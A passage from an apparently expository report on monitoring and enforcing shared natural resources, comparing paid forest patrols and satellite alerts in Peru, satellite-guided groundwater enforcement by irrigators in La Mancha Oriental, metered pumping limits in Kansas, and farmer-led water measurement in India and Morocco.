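The researchers give a good reason to doubt the alternative explanation, motivational crowding out. Only the monitors received money, so other members' incentives had not changed. The researchers also found no detectable change in how much people cared about forest issues, which uses they considered acceptable, or how far ahead they looked when thinking about the forest. Attendance at general assemblies did not fall, so the change did not spread to the rest of community life.

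This evidence doesn't quite rule out crowding out. A member who was never offered payment may well feel foolish patrolling for nothing beside a paid neighbour. Survey answers about caring for the forest are also weaker evidence of motives than offers to a patrol, which at least involve money. But members could have offered less simply because an outside organisation was already paying for patrols, with no change in their motives, so task substitution fits the evidence better.

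A survey of the same communities after the payments had ended would show whether members started patrolling again or agreed to pay the monitors themselves. The evidence covers two years in which the programme was still running. The alerts are free, but the phones and monthly payments are not. A community that has come to depend on paid monitors and is less willing to pay for them is in a weak position if the outside money stops.

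In Peru, paid villagers, not the satellite, took over patrolling from most residents, and they still had to walk through the forest to do it. The communities chose these monitors and decided what to do with their findings. Japanese mountain villages also took patrolling away from most residents when they hired detectives, and this was still community enforcement.

### How much of the effect came from the satellites

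The Peruvian trial doesn't show how much the alerts contributed, because communities received them together with chosen monitors and training with pay, while the comparison group received none of these. Paying three people to patrol might have had the same effect without satellite alerts, or the alerts might have been enough without pay. Slough and colleagues call for trials that test the parts separately, to see whether a cheaper programme would work.

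The monitors' records are only weak evidence that the alerts helped. Over the first year, the number of clearings they reported each month doubled, while the distance they walked and the number of patrols stayed about the same. The researchers attribute this to learning, either from the alerts or from experience in the forest, but a patrol without alerts might also have learned where to look. The monitors could also find clearings too small for the satellite system to detect, so the total of 8,107 reports is not a count of successful alerts.

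Comparing countries does not isolate the effect of satellite alerts. Monitors in Liberia and Uganda patrolled without alerts and forest use did not fall, but those villages differed from Peru's communities in other ways, any of which could matter more than the alerts. Residents did most of the cutting in the Liberian and Ugandan villages, while Peru's communities faced outsiders whom almost everyone wanted gone. Liberian monitors also made only three patrols in the year.

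To isolate the effect of the alerts, a trial would need at least three groups of communities: one with paid patrols and alerts, one with paid patrols only, and one with neither. It would also need to be much larger, because 76 communities were too few to measure the effect of the full programme precisely, and the effect of adding alerts to patrols is presumably smaller.

*The impact of near-real-time deforestation alerts across the tropics* (2021), by Fanny Moffette, Jennifer Alix-Garcia and two colleagues, examines a free alert system offered outside community programmes, without organised local patrols. They found no reduction in deforestation in Latin America. In African countries, the probability of deforestation fell by about 18 per cent where people had subscribed to the alerts. Because subscribers chose to sign up, this comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, even with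 statistical adjustments. Slough and colleagues suggest that alerts have had so little effect partly because local governments and communities often don't receive the data.

Since the mid-2000s, Brazil's government has used a satellite system called DETER to direct federal inspectors to new clearings in the Amazon, where they can issue fines and seize equipment. Simply comparing places with many and few fines would not show the effect of enforcement, because inspectors go where deforestation is worst. *DETER-ing Deforestation in the Amazon* (2023), by Juliano Assunção, Clarissa Gandour and Romero Rocha, uses differences in cloud cover instead. Clouds hide clearings from the satellite, so inspectors have less to go on in a municipality that happens to be under cloud for much of the year. Provided that clouds do not affect clearing in some other way, such as through rainfall, which the researchers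 adjusted for, they weaken enforcement in some places almost at random.

Deforestation was higher where clouds had weakened enforcement. The researchers concluded that monitoring and enforcement had substantially reduced clearing, and they found no evidence that it had moved to neighbouring municipalities. This is the strongest evidence here that satellites can improve enforcement, but a public agency, not the community, read the images, judged the cases and imposed the fines. The estimate also covers the alerts and the inspectors together, so again we can't separate the effect of the satellites from that of the people who acted on the alerts.

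The Chinese trial varied who received the information while keeping the monitors the same. In *Citizen monitoring of waterways decreases pollution in China* (Buntaine, Zhang and Hunnicutt, 2021), volunteers measured water quality in urban waterways that were due for a clean-up. Pollution fell where the results went to local and provincial authorities, but posters that told the public about the results had no detectable effect. Residents have few means of stopping a factory upstream, whereas an official can order it to stop and can get into trouble with the provincial government for failing to. Where a community has no power over the people causing the damage, as the divers of Puerto Peñasco discovered, better information helps mainly if it reaches somebody who has that power.

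## Satellite monitoring run by irrigators in La Mancha Oriental, Spain

The irrigators of La Mancha Oriental, in south-eastern Spain, can act on what their monitoring finds, whereas residents along the Chinese waterways had few means of stopping the pollution they knew about. Since 2000, the irrigators' association has used satellite images to estimate how much groundwater each farm uses. If a farm exceeds its allocation, a jury of fellow irrigators can fine the farmer and cut the farm's water for the following year.

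The aquifer lies under a dry plain, where about 10,000 wells irrigate up to 125,000 hectares of cereals, vegetables, vines and nut trees. Satellite monitoring was not randomly assigned, and there is no comparison group. But the irrigators' association has used it to enforce its limits for about 25 years, while most of the randomised trials ran for a year or two.

### Why the farmers organised

Farmers in La Mancha Oriental began pumping heavily in the 1970s and 1980s. The aquifer feeds the Júcar, a river that also supplies irrigators downstream in Valencia, so a falling water table left less water for Valencia. The conflict peaked during a drought in the early 1990s. According to *Institutional Bricolage Processes of Irrigated Agriculture in Eastern Mancha, Spain* (Molano, 2025), the Valencian irrigators had more political influence and pressed the state to close wells upstream. The state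 authority for the Júcar basin threatened to intervene. The neighbouring Guadiana basin already had strict limits, so farmers could see what intervention might mean.

In October 1994, the farmers founded an association so that they would stay in control. They inventoried the wells using field visits and satellite images, and voluntarily started planning each farm's water use in advance. The government later made the plans compulsory and the satellite checks official. Molano's interviewees partly credited the founders' technical training and the river authority's president, who was a hydrogeologist, which was rare in Spain at the time. Farmers who use other aquifers may have neither advantage.

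The farmers also needed something from the state, since many had no formal right to the water they pumped. Molina Abellán, who was the association's president when he gave this account, describes the bargain they struck in 1995 in *Gestión de las Comunidades de Usuarios de aguas subterráneas para la sostenibilidad* (2019). The farmers promised to save water and stop converting new land to irrigation, and the state promised to recognise existing irrigated land. Old satellite images helped establish who had irrigated what. In his example, land that was green in the spring of 1985 got 4,000 cubic metres per hectare, and land that was green that summer got 5,850. Land that first showed signs of irrigation in 2001 got nothing. The images therefore helped farmers secure water rights as well as exposing overuse, which may have made it easier for members to accept the use of images.

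Joining was voluntary at first. Since 1998, however, the river authority has issued the yearly pumping permits only through the association, so anyone who wants to pump legally has to belong to it. Ostrom's herders, by contrast, could refuse their contract. The farmers of Jorquera and La Recueja have refused to join anyway. They water their vegetable gardens from the river through ditches, under rules that go back to 1839, and they told Molano that the association's members had depleted the aquifer and were unfit to manage it.

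The association is also much larger than most. Hoogesteger suggests that user management works best with a few hundred to a thousand users, but this association had about 10,000 farmers in 2023. It manages its size partly through 178 local irrigation groups, which represented all but 1,858 of the farmers, who were individual members. All members may attend the general assembly, which meets twice a year, approves the annual plan and elects the board and some of the jury. The association, officially the Junta Central de Regantes de la Mancha Oriental (2025), called members to Albacete on 29 November 2025 to elect its officers again.

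### One farm's year

Each autumn, the assembly votes on the rules for the next season. The river authority decides how much water members may pump in total, and each permit holder gets a proportional share. A separate local advisory service estimates how much water each crop needs per hectare. By 31 March, farmers must file a cultivation plan listing the crop on every plot. The association multiplies each crop's hectares by its official water need per hectare, and if the total exceeds the farm's allocation, the farmer must change the plan.

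Suppose a farm has 30 irrigated hectares and an allocation of 100,000 cubic metres. At the water-use values that the river authority, Confederación Hidrográfica del Júcar (2024), published for the 2024–25 season, 5 hectares of maize and 25 of barley use exactly that amount. The farmer harvests the barley and then sows forage sorghum on 2 of the barley hectares without telling the association.

| Crop | Hectares | Official water use (m³ per hectare) | Computed use (m³) |
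|---|---|---|---|
| Maize, in the plan | 5 | 7,000 | 35,000 |
| Barley, in the plan | 25 | 2,600 | 65,000 |
| Forage sorghum after the barley, not in the plan | 2 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Total | | | 110,000 |

The association's software, SpiderWebGIS, receives new images at least every five days and draws a vegetation curve for each plot. A barley field turns green in spring and fades before the harvest. On the two hectares of sorghum, the curve rises again in July, and the staff can tell from its shape and timing what is probably growing there. They then ask the farmer for an explanation, which may happen by phone, at the office or in the field. If the farmer had only swapped crops and stayed within the allocation, the staff would correct their records and take no further action.

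This farm is 10,000 cubic metres over its limit, so its case goes to the jury. A member of the association's board chairs the jury, the association's secretary keeps the record, and the assembly elects two more members. The staff present the vegetation curves, maps of the plots, photographs from field visits and the official crop values, and the farmer can also present evidence.

In a field test on 344 randomly chosen plots, the satellite method identified more than 96 per cent of crops correctly and confused irrigated with unirrigated land less than 1 per cent of the time. The visits and explanations are still needed as a second check, because most flags can be false when few farms overuse water.

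The jury never sees how much water farmers actually use, because the association calculates use from the crops. If a farmer gives maize 8,000 cubic metres per hectare in a hot summer, the association still counts 7,000, which leaves 5,000 cubic metres uncounted on 5 hectares. Farmers can opt for a meter instead, but few do. Those whom Hoogesteger interviewed said that the fixed crop values gave them more flexibility, especially in very dry years. Satellite monitoring here mainly limits which crops people grow and on how much land, and it limits pumping only to the extent that pumping depends on those choices.

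### What a breach costs

The jury imposes a fine and cuts the following year's allocation by the amount overused plus 10 per cent. The farm in the example loses 11,000 cubic metres, which leaves it 89,000. Over the two years, it gets 199,000 cubic metres, compared with 200,000 if it had kept to its allocation.

Having to repay the water makes light fines workable. In 2007 and 2008, the state paid farmers between €0.19 and €0.25 per cubic metre to leave water in the ground. At those prices, the extra 10,000 cubic metres are worth about €1,900 to €2,500, so a €600 fine alone would cost less than the water. But a farmer who expects to repay the water with interest gains only its use a year early, and a modest fine can easily exceed the value of that.

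A farmer with a good reason to use more water in one year can also do so legally by saving water the year before. Under the rules for 2024–25, farms smaller than 70 hectares can apply for a two-year plan. They may use at most 90 per cent of their allocation in the first year and can carry some of the unused water into the second.

Farmers who reject the jury's decision face the river authority, which can impose much higher penalties.

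| Seriousness of the breach | Fine from the irrigators' jury | Fine from the river authority |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | €600 | Up to €10,000 |
| Severe | €6,000 | €10,000 to €500,000 |
| Very severe | Up to €80,000 | €500,000 to €1,000,000 |

The authority can also charge €0.12 for each cubic metre of overuse and take the farmer to court. Hoogesteger reports that the authority had never needed to go that far and that very few cases reached it. In 2012, the Spanish Supreme Court accepted remote-sensing data as evidence, so a farmer cannot count on a judge to dismiss the images.

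The jury's fines rise with the seriousness of the breach, as Ostrom's fifth principle recommends. Most of the people Hoogesteger interviewed stressed the importance of having fellow irrigators judge the cases, under rules the members had adopted. That may well be why farmers accept the rulings. But for a severe breach, a farmer can pay either €6,000 to the association or at least €10,000 to the state, and would probably choose the association even without respecting the jury. The low number of appeals is therefore weak evidence that farmers see the jury as legitimate.

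### Breaches and pumping since 2000

The volume of water under sanction peaked at 7.03 million cubic metres in 2002 and has stayed below 0.6 million since 2008. The share of cases that end in a sanction has also fallen. Staff attribute this to learning, and one technician said of farmers that "they have learned that they cannot fool the system". Farmers sometimes challenged the association's decisions and found that the images were right.

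Pumping fell too, from an average of 380 million cubic metres a year in 2000–2006 to 296 million in 2007–2023. Hoogesteger considers the satellite system a key reason, because sanctions and pumping fell in parallel. But the breaches that the jury punished came to less than 2 per cent of pumping even in the peak year, so the system cannot have worked mainly by stopping them. If enforcement caused the fall, it did so mainly by deterring farmers who would otherwise have pumped more, and nobody can count those farmers directly.

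The state also lowered pumping by finishing pipes in 2001 that let some farmers use river water instead of groundwater, up to 35 million cubic metres a year. The pipes were already in use during most of the earlier period, so they explain little of the fall in pumping between the two periods unless farmers drew much more river water after 2006. In 2007 and 2008, the state paid farmers about €18 million in total not to irrigate, buying 27.3 and then 50.6 million cubic metres of water rights. Spread over the 17 years of the later period, the purchases average less than 5 million cubic metres a year, out of a fall of 84 million.

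The river authority's limits were probably more important. It cut permits to below 300 million cubic metres a year during the drought of 2005–2008, and they stayed low after the drought ended. The satellites may have made this lower limit possible to enforce. Monteagudo (2026), *WWF alerta del "suicidio hídrico" del acuífero*, reports a WWF estimate that farmers pump 370 million cubic metres a year from the aquifer to the west, which feeds the Tablas de Daimiel wetlands, when only 199 million are available. However, the two aquifers differ in more than their monitoring.

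The evidence for the system's success comes largely from people with a stake in it. Hoogesteger and his colleagues held 21 interviews with farmers, association staff, river authority staff and university researchers. They started with contacts at the University of Castilla-La Mancha, which developed the satellite tool, and found other interviewees through them, so farmers who resent the system may have been less likely to be included. Some of the co-authors had also helped to develop the tool, though none of this makes the figures wrong. Molano's 13 interviews did include critics, among them environmentalists and a Jorquera irrigator. The case is also not a fresh test of Ostrom's principles, because researchers had already used it to assess them, according to SES Library, an online collection of case studies.

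### Whether the aquifer has recovered

The pumping figures are also satellite estimates, so any pumping the enforcement system misses is missing from them too. Water levels in observation wells are a more independent check. Hoogesteger describes a general decline from 1995 to 2010, then stable levels until 2023.

In *Pumping Strategies in Data-Sparse Environments*, a preprint from November 2025, Godoy, Butler and Gómez-Hernández related yearly pumping estimates to the average change in water level at 35 monitoring points since 2010. They found that the water table falls by an average of 0.17 metres a year at the current pumping rate of about 310 million cubic metres a year. They estimate that it would hold steady at 305 million, a cut of only 1.6 per cent, and rise by almost a metre a year at 275 million, the river authority's target.

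These two accounts differ less than they seem to. The 95 per cent interval for the break-even rate runs from 285 to 315 million, which includes current pumping, so the aquifer may be roughly stable or still falling slowly. Even stable levels are of limited benefit to people downstream, because some of the water that now keeps the wells from falling would otherwise have flowed into the Júcar. Confederación Hidrográfica del Júcar's *Actividad de la Oficina de Planificación Hidrológica*, a report on the authority's work in 2025, notes that pumping has reduced the aquifer's contribution to the river and that in droughts some stretches have lost water to the aquifer.

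The preprint also reports that in 2023, an exceptionally dry year, the water table fell much further than the estimated pumping would predict. Godoy and colleagues think the satellite method undercounted pumping because irrigated crops under severe drought stress look less green, and the software may have classed them as unirrigated. If so, the association's monitoring is least reliable during severe droughts, when farmers have the most reason to overpump.

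Pumping averaged about 312 million cubic metres a year in the five years to 2023, above the basin plan's limit of 300 million, which is due to fall to 275 million by 2027. Yet sanctions covered less than 0.2 per cent of the volume pumped. This may be partly because the farmers' water rights add up to 470.8 million cubic metres a year, far more than the plan allows them to use. As in Chen and Szolnoki's model, compliance cannot protect a resource if the legal shares are too large.

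The official plan for reaching the lower target relies mainly on river water. Going from 312 to 275 million cubic metres a year means cutting 37 million, and a second set of pipes is to replace 35 million of groundwater with river water on about 9,000 hectares. The tender budgets in Confederación Hidrográfica del Júcar's *Resolución de 1 de junio de 2026* (2026) total about €76 million. The association will run the new pipes for 25 years, but the state will own them. In a drought, the rules may let farmers pump groundwater again in place of the river water. Success here has required a lot of public money and another source of water, and many overused aquifers have neither.

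### Orchards and small wells

Satellites are much better at monitoring annual crops than trees and vines. Between 2000 and 2023, the area of woody crops, mainly vines, almonds and pistachios, grew from about 1,000 hectares to 41,000, around a third of the irrigated land. An almond orchard is green in summer whether it gets no irrigation, a little or a lot. According to the 2025 activity report, satellites still have difficulty telling irrigated woody crops from rain-fed ones, and Hoogesteger writes that the data are not accurate enough to support sanctions with full legal guarantees. The association therefore uses meters and more inspections for these crops, but its control over them is much less reliable than over annual crops.

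The rules nevertheless make some use of the images. For 2024–25, the table of official crop values divided nut and olive orchards into six bands by vegetation index. An orchard with an index between 0.40 and 0.45 counted as using 3,250 cubic metres of water per hectare, and one between 0.45 and 0.50 as using 3,750. For a 10-hectare orchard near the boundary, a difference of 0.01 in the reading can add 5,000 cubic metres to its computed use. The farmer would have good reason to contest a fine based on so small a difference.

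The association and the river authority disagree about whether satellite images or meters would work better. Both told Molano that some farmers declare that they will give their trees only a little extra water, but then irrigate them fully. The association said that it could detect this from vegetation indices. The authority replied that images can measure areas and identify crops, but that only a meter can prove overuse. The association thinks meters are not much use either, because farmers in Spain own and maintain them and can tamper with them. Both objections are valid, which is a good reason to use images and meters together.

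The rules already do this to some extent. If a farm's meter shows much less or much more water than its crops should need, the authority can demand a technical report and figures for the farm's electricity consumption. A farmer who can't justify the difference goes back to the crop table in the following seasons. A farmer who fails to file a cultivation plan on time has to use a meter for two seasons.

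Small wells are a second gap. Spanish law lets landowners pump up to 7,000 cubic metres a year without a formal concession, although in an overused aquifer they still need authorisation. The authority says this exemption was originally for household use, but many of these wells now irrigate crops. Both the authority and the association told Molano that the number of small wells had increased considerably, even though there had been no new concessions since 1997. By the official values for crop water use, 7,000 cubic metres is enough for 1 hectare of maize or more than 4 hectares of vines. The wells are supposed to have meters, but a farmer in Jorquera said they did not.

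Orchards and small wells have both spread where enforcement is weak. Deterrence theory predicts this if people move their pumping to places where detection is less likely, and motivational crowding out could also contribute. But farmers might have planted profitable trees and drilled wells anyway. Molano reports that irrigators justify the small wells by saying their allocations are too low. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know whether farmers under close satellite monitoring were more likely than others to drill a small well, and nobody has made that comparison.

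### Who holds the records

Satellite monitoring did not obviously displace any older form of community monitoring in La Mancha Oriental. The irrigators' association was only about two years old when it began exploring the technology with the university. Until then it had relied on meters, and it had no long tradition of patrols. The case therefore shows that a new association can build its enforcement around satellites, but it offers little evidence about what happens when satellite monitoring is introduced in a community that already polices itself.

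The association and the state's river authority co-manage irrigation, though not as equals. The authority sets the total amount of water, approves the crop values, receives every farm's cultivation plan and learns of every breach. The association writes the detailed rules, checks the farms and judges its members. Before the authority issued the rules for 2024–25, it gave the association ten days to object, and two days later the association replied that it had no objections. The two may already have agreed on the rules, or the association may have seen little point in objecting.

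New national rules may shift the balance further. Ministerio para la Transición Ecológica y el Reto Demográfico's *Orden TED/1191/2024* (2024) requires water users in nationally controlled basins to install meters that keep electronic records and to send the readings to the river authorities. Confederación Hidrográfica del Júcar (2025) applied the order to La Mancha Oriental for the 2025–26 season. The crop table remains in use for now, and the water use of metered farms that fail to send their readings is calculated from it.

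If meters on every well eventually send readings to the river authority, farmers will probably lose the flexibility they value in the crop table, and satellite images will no longer be the main evidence. The jury could still hear cases, since a meter reading does not show why a farmer overpumped or how severe the penalty should be. But the authority would see each breach first and could decide which cases to leave to the irrigators.

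## Meters and satellites in other aquifers

In Sheridan 6, an area of north-west Kansas, the state already receives every well's meter readings and punishes breaches of the pumping limits, as the Júcar authority may come to do in La Mancha Oriental. The Kansas irrigators wrote the limits themselves. Sheridan 6 covers 255 square kilometres of the High Plains aquifer, which runs from South Dakota to Texas. The water table there had fallen by as much as 9 metres since 1980, and very little rain or river water replaces what farmers pump.

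### Local limits and state penalties in Kansas

*Unlocking aquifer sustainability through irrigator-driven groundwater conservation* (Orduña Alegría, Zipper and colleagues, 2024) traces the limits to talks among irrigators that began in 2008. In 2012 the state legislature let local groundwater districts propose binding plans, and Sheridan 6 was the first area to use the new law. The state's chief engineer approved the plan after 11 public hearings, and from 2013 every holder of a water right in the area had to comply.

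Each farm may apply 140 centimetres of water to its irrigated land over five years, an average of 28 centimetres a year, compared with about 36 before. A farmer can use 40 centimetres in a dry year and make up for it later, pool the allocations of several wells, and carry up to 13 centimetres of unused water into the next five years. Kansas law would normally cut off the newest water rights first in a shortage, but the plan spreads the reduction over everyone.

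The state has required meters on all but household wells since the early 1990s, and its officials check them. Irrigators in Sheridan 6 report their use every two weeks. Anyone who fails to report is treated as having used the whole year's allocation, so irrigators gain nothing by hiding a reading. Exceeding the five-year limit by less than about 4,900 cubic metres costs $1,000 a day. A farmer who exceeds it by more loses all the associated water rights for two years, and officials lock the meters and check the fields. There are only two levels of penalty, and the lower is far heavier than the jury's starting penalty of €600 in La Mancha Oriental. Orduña Alegría and colleagues suggest that simple rules may be more valuable than finely graduated ones.

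Farmers pump more in dry years, so the researchers related each year's pumping to its rainfall. They found that farmers pumped about 25 per cent less in 2013–2022 than in 2002–2012 at similar rainfall. They also report that the water table's decline slowed by about 65 per cent, from an average of 42.7 centimetres a year to 18.3, though those two averages give a slowdown of 57 per cent.

A modest cut in pumping can slow the decline this much because the water table falls only by the difference between pumping and inflow. Suppose farmers pump 100 units a year and 56 flow back in, leaving a shortfall of 44. Cutting pumping to 75 reduces the shortfall to 19, a drop of 57 per cent. The researchers expect the inflow to shrink as the aquifer adjusts, so the decline will probably speed up again. The irrigators have renewed the plan twice without tightening it.

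The reduction does not seem to have cost farmers much. Over the first five years, maize growers in Sheridan 6 applied 23 per cent less water per hectare than growers within about 3 kilometres of the boundary. They harvested 1 per cent less, spent less on energy for pumping, and had 33 per cent more cash left over. These figures come from only 31 farm reports, which farmers provided voluntarily.

Other parts of western Kansas have since adopted plans under the same law, with the same kind of meters. A plan for the whole groundwater district around Sheridan 6, in force since 2018, has produced no statistically significant change in water use. One in Wichita County, farther south, began in 2021 and cut irrigation by an estimated 39.5 per cent. Good meters and state penalties therefore cannot by themselves explain what happened in Sheridan 6. Orduña Alegría and colleagues point to its small size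 and the similar conditions its farms face, which made it possible to agree on one simple limit.

### From crop water use to pumping

Few places have meters as good as those in Kansas, and satellites are the obvious substitute. Managers of the La Mancha Oriental aquifer use them to identify crops, then look up each crop's official water use in a table. A more ambitious method is to estimate how much water each field lost to the air, through evaporation from the soil and through the leaves. Evaporation cools a field, so most models that do this start from the field's temperature, measured from space, and add weather data. OpenET, an American platform, averages the estimates of six models. A NASA presentation lists California among the states that use OpenET for water-use reporting, so errors in its estimates can affect individual farmers.

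Estimating pumping from crop water use takes several more steps. Suppose the satellite estimate of crop water use on a 50-hectare field is 600 millimetres over the season. If 100 millimetres came from rain, irrigation supplied the other 500. Some pumped water never reaches the crop, because it leaks, blows away or sinks below the roots. If the crop uses 90 per cent of the pumped water, the farmer pumped about 556 millimetres, or 278,000 cubic metres over the whole field. If the crop uses only 83 per cent, the farmer pumped about 301,000 cubic metres. The last step is to identify which well supplied the field.

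Researchers have checked different stages of this calculation. *Assessing the accuracy of OpenET satellite-based evapotranspiration data* (2024) compares the estimates of crop water use with measurements from 152 ground stations, most of them towers that measure the water vapour rising from the land. In *Toward field-scale groundwater pumping and improved groundwater management using remote sensing* (2024), Ott, Majumdar and colleagues checked pumping at the well, using meters in Diamond Valley, Nevada, and Harney Basin, Oregon. In *Estimating irrigation water use from remotely sensed evapotranspiration data*, Zipper, Kastens and colleagues used records from 43 Kansas fields and the meters in Sheridan 6.

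| What the satellite estimate was checked against | Result |
|---|---|
| Crop water use at ground stations on cropland | Average error of 17% a month, and 6% too low overall |
| Metered pumping per field, Nevada and Oregon | Average error of 11% |
| Total metered pumping, Diamond Valley | Within 7% |
| Total metered pumping, Harney Basin | Within 17% |
| Farmers' irrigation records, 43 Kansas fields | 5% too high on average |
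| Total metered pumping, Sheridan 6 | 55% too high on average |

The large error in Sheridan 6 is surprising, because farmers there waste little water and the meters are reliable. On the 43 fields elsewhere in Kansas, the farmers had told the researchers exactly what land they irrigated, but in Sheridan 6 the researchers had to work this out from maps. A map may count the corners of a square field as irrigated, even though a sprinkler that turns around the centre leaves them dry. For about half of the groups of wells and fields, the mapped area differed from the reported area by more than 10 per cent.

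Rain probably caused more of the error. The researchers think they underestimated how much rain the crops had used, and so attributed too much of the water to irrigation. The overestimate was largest in the dry year of 2020, when crops could draw on moisture left in the soil from a wet 2019. The estimates also varied by model, and the six models' figures for pumping in Sheridan 6 ranged from 16 to 125 per cent above the meter readings. In any one year, the models' typical figures for irrigated maize differed by 156 to 270 millimetres, compared with an average limit of 280 millimetres that farmers had agreed to.

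An enforcer who relied on these estimates would accuse many innocent people, because the estimated depth of irrigation was 42 per cent too high on average across the groups of wells. With that error, a farmer who had applied 25 centimetres, within the average allowance of 28, would appear to have applied more than 35. In La Mancha Oriental, the satellite method seems instead to underestimate pumping in severe droughts.

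Averaging over several years reduces random errors, which suits a five-year limit like the one in Sheridan 6. On the 43 fields, the typical error fell from 81 millimetres for single years to 48 for multi-year averages. In Sheridan 6, five-year averaging also brought the estimated volumes for the groups of wells much closer to a consistent pattern, but they were still 57 per cent too high on average, because averaging cannot remove an error in the same direction every year. Zipper and colleagues removed the overall bias by correcting for rainfall, but they needed the meters to work out the correction. The Nevada and Oregon estimates also depended on meters, which Ott and colleagues used to establish how pumping relates to crop water use.

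The reported accuracy also leaves out some of the hardest cases. An earlier version of the Nevada and Oregon study, *Toward Sustainable Groundwater Management*, reports removing discrepancies in the meter data before fitting the models. Zipper and colleagues similarly dropped fields whose recorded irrigation was less than half or more than one and a half times the satellite estimate. This makes sense for testing a method when the records may contain mistakes, but an enforcer would be most interested in those fields. A meter that shows half the water the crop evidently used may have broken, or somebody may have stopped it deliberately. Satellites look more useful for choosing which meters to inspect than for setting fines.

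Diamond Valley may be a good place to try this. According to EDF, an American environmental organisation, holders of groundwater rights there drew up a plan to cut pumping by up to 40 per cent in some places after the state declared the valley a critical area. Better estimates may also protect farmers. *Groundwater use can be accurately monitored with satellites using remote sensing platform* (DeFranco, 2024) reports that the standard values assumed for water use in the valley were far higher than what farmers actually used.

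### State monitoring in Mancha Occidental

The aquifer directly west of La Mancha Oriental also had meters, crop tables and satellite images. It covers 5,500 square kilometres and feeds the Tablas de Daimiel wetlands. In this aquifer, the state's river authority for the Guadiana basin set the limits, collected the data and imposed the fines. *Sticks and Carrots* (Closas, Molle and Hernández-Mora, 2017) describes three decades in which little of this worked.

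The trouble started with the register of wells. A 1985 law gave owners three years to register, and the authority received 12,000 applications on the last day. By one estimate, the aquifer had nearly 40,000 wells in 2008, 17,000 of them registered. The authority could impose its limits only on wells it knew about, so farmers who registered accepted a quota while their unregistered neighbours could go on pumping. The limits were also very tight. From 1994, farmers could use 2,000 cubic metres per hectare on most crops, less than a third of what La Mancha Oriental's current table allows for maize.

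Fines ranged from €3,000 to €30,000, but the authority had four agents for the whole aquifer, or one for every 1,375 square kilometres. Satellite images could show the agents which plots had used too much water, but they still had to visit those plots, and when they sealed a well, the police went with them to prevent trouble.

European Union payments were meant to make the limits bearable, but they weakened the rules further. From 1993, farmers could earn money by halving their use from an assumed 4,200 cubic metres per hectare to 2,100. After the legal limit fell to 2,000 the following year, the programme paid some farmers who were pumping more than the law allowed.

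About 20 municipal associations represented some 17,000 irrigators, and the law obliged them to form a general one, which took nine years. According to Closas and colleagues, farming unions took control of many of the local groups, which turned into lobbies for subsidies. For several years the groups' only income was the fee that members paid them for handling the European payments. Rivalries between villages also made it harder for them to act together.

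The authority also spent €6.6 million on 1,700 meters under the European programme, and later agreed to provide €7 million for another 2,700, which would send readings to both the associations and the authority. A WWF employee said in an interview that some farmers tampered with their meters or sabotaged them, and that many of the associations knew who was pumping too much but rarely reported anyone. Both claims rest on that interview alone, so it is unclear how common tampering was. They fit the rest of the account, since the associations had written none of the limits and had little reason to defend them.

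The water table rose again from 2010, but Closas and colleagues attribute this to an unusually wet period. *Revisiting groundwater overdraft based on the experience of the Mancha Occidental Aquifer* describes how extreme rainfall restored the aquifer and its wetlands to a nearly pristine state after 40 years of ineffective measures. The rise in the water level alone therefore doesn't show that the meters worked.

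In 2017 the state delegated the checking and sealing of meters in the largest part of the aquifer to a new users' community, and Confederación Hidrográfica del Guadiana's *Resolución de 24 de febrero de 2026* (2026) extends the arrangement to February 2030. The attached technical rules suggest which tricks officials expect. The pipe from the well to the meter must be visible along its whole length and have no branches. An electric meter must share its power supply with the pump, so that neither can run without the other. The rules forbid meters with a reset button unless they keep a permanent record of the total.

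Users can now inspect and seal a neighbour's meter, but the authority still makes the larger decisions. Its board approved the pumping limits for 2026 (Confederación Hidrográfica del Guadiana, 2025), and the authority's *Anuncio de formalización de contratos* (2024) records a contract to map irrigated crops and estimate their water use by satellite until 2027. The new arrangement has not obviously solved overpumping, since WWF still estimates that users pump nearly twice the available water from the aquifer.

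Police involvement has not ended illegal pumping in Spain either. In a 2024 review of the Almonte-Marismas aquifer, which supplies the Doñana wetlands in Andalusia, WWF España acknowledged progress by the authorities and security forces but found that illegal groundwater use persisted in Spain. WWF campaigns to protect these wetlands, so its accounts of the two aquifers are not neutral.

### Farmers who measure their own wells

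*Water Commons and Information Commons* (Bruns, 2014) describes a project in Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, where farmers measured rainfall and the water level in their wells to estimate how much water the coming season would offer. They then added up what their planned crops would need and discussed the two totals at a meeting. The project had no limits or fines, and any changes were voluntary, but many farmers switched from irrigated rice to crops that needed less water and often earned more. In many places, the change was large enough to help raise the water table, though Bruns notes that there was little systematic comparison between areas.

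Bruns suggests several reasons why information might be enough. Some farmers may not have known that other crops paid better. Others may have been willing to hold back if their neighbours did. If nobody drills a deep well, everyone can draw cheaply on shallow ones, but once a few people drill, the water table drops and the rest have to follow. Meetings where people announce their crops can assure these farmers, like the conditional cooperators in Ostrom's account, that others will hold back too. Neighbours can also see whether people planted what they announced, because crops are in plain view. Satellite monitoring in La Mancha Oriental also depends on crops being visible.

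In a follow-up study of selected sites, the share of communities collecting groundwater data fell from 88 per cent in 2008 to 31 per cent in 2012, after the project had ended. The share holding meetings to compare supply and demand fell from 92 to 33 per cent. Communities were more likely to continue if they kept a link with an outside organisation, such as one that provided credit or collected milk. Some farmers told Bruns that they still considered water when choosing crops and discussed it with neighbours who shared a well. If so, the measurements may have had most of their effect in the first few years.

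Bruns, who was helping to design a similar project, proposed using satellites to do some of the work. Satellites could estimate rainfall and crop water use cheaply, and farmers could receive the figures by text message, but satellites can't measure the water level in a well. The earlier project had also found that farmers trusted their own rainfall measurements more than official statistics. Bruns therefore recommended that communities measure their own rain for at least the first few years, then rely more on satellites if they were willing. This would be a deliberate form of task substitution, delayed until people had learned what they could from doing the task themselves. Bruns made the proposal before the project had results, so it is not evidence that the approach works.

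### Shared information in three countries

Sanchis-Ibor, Bouzidi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Enhanced Information Systems and Citizen Science Improve Groundwater Governance?*, expected that a good data-sharing tool would help farmers build an organisation. Over four years they worked on a phone application in three aquifers. Farmers would enter how much they pumped and receive information about the aquifer, weather forecasts and irrigation advice.

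In Ain Timguenay, in the mountains of Morocco, farmers had no association when the project began. About a dozen of them learned to measure their wells with cheap, locally made probes, and the results helped people agree that the aquifer was in trouble. But the farmers would not use the application, because they did not know who would see the data or what decisions it would serve. By March 2024, after six years of drought, many wells had dried up and the shared measurements had almost stopped. Many farmers still used the probes but kept the results to themselves. The project led to four new associations, two of which were interested in running their own monitoring later.

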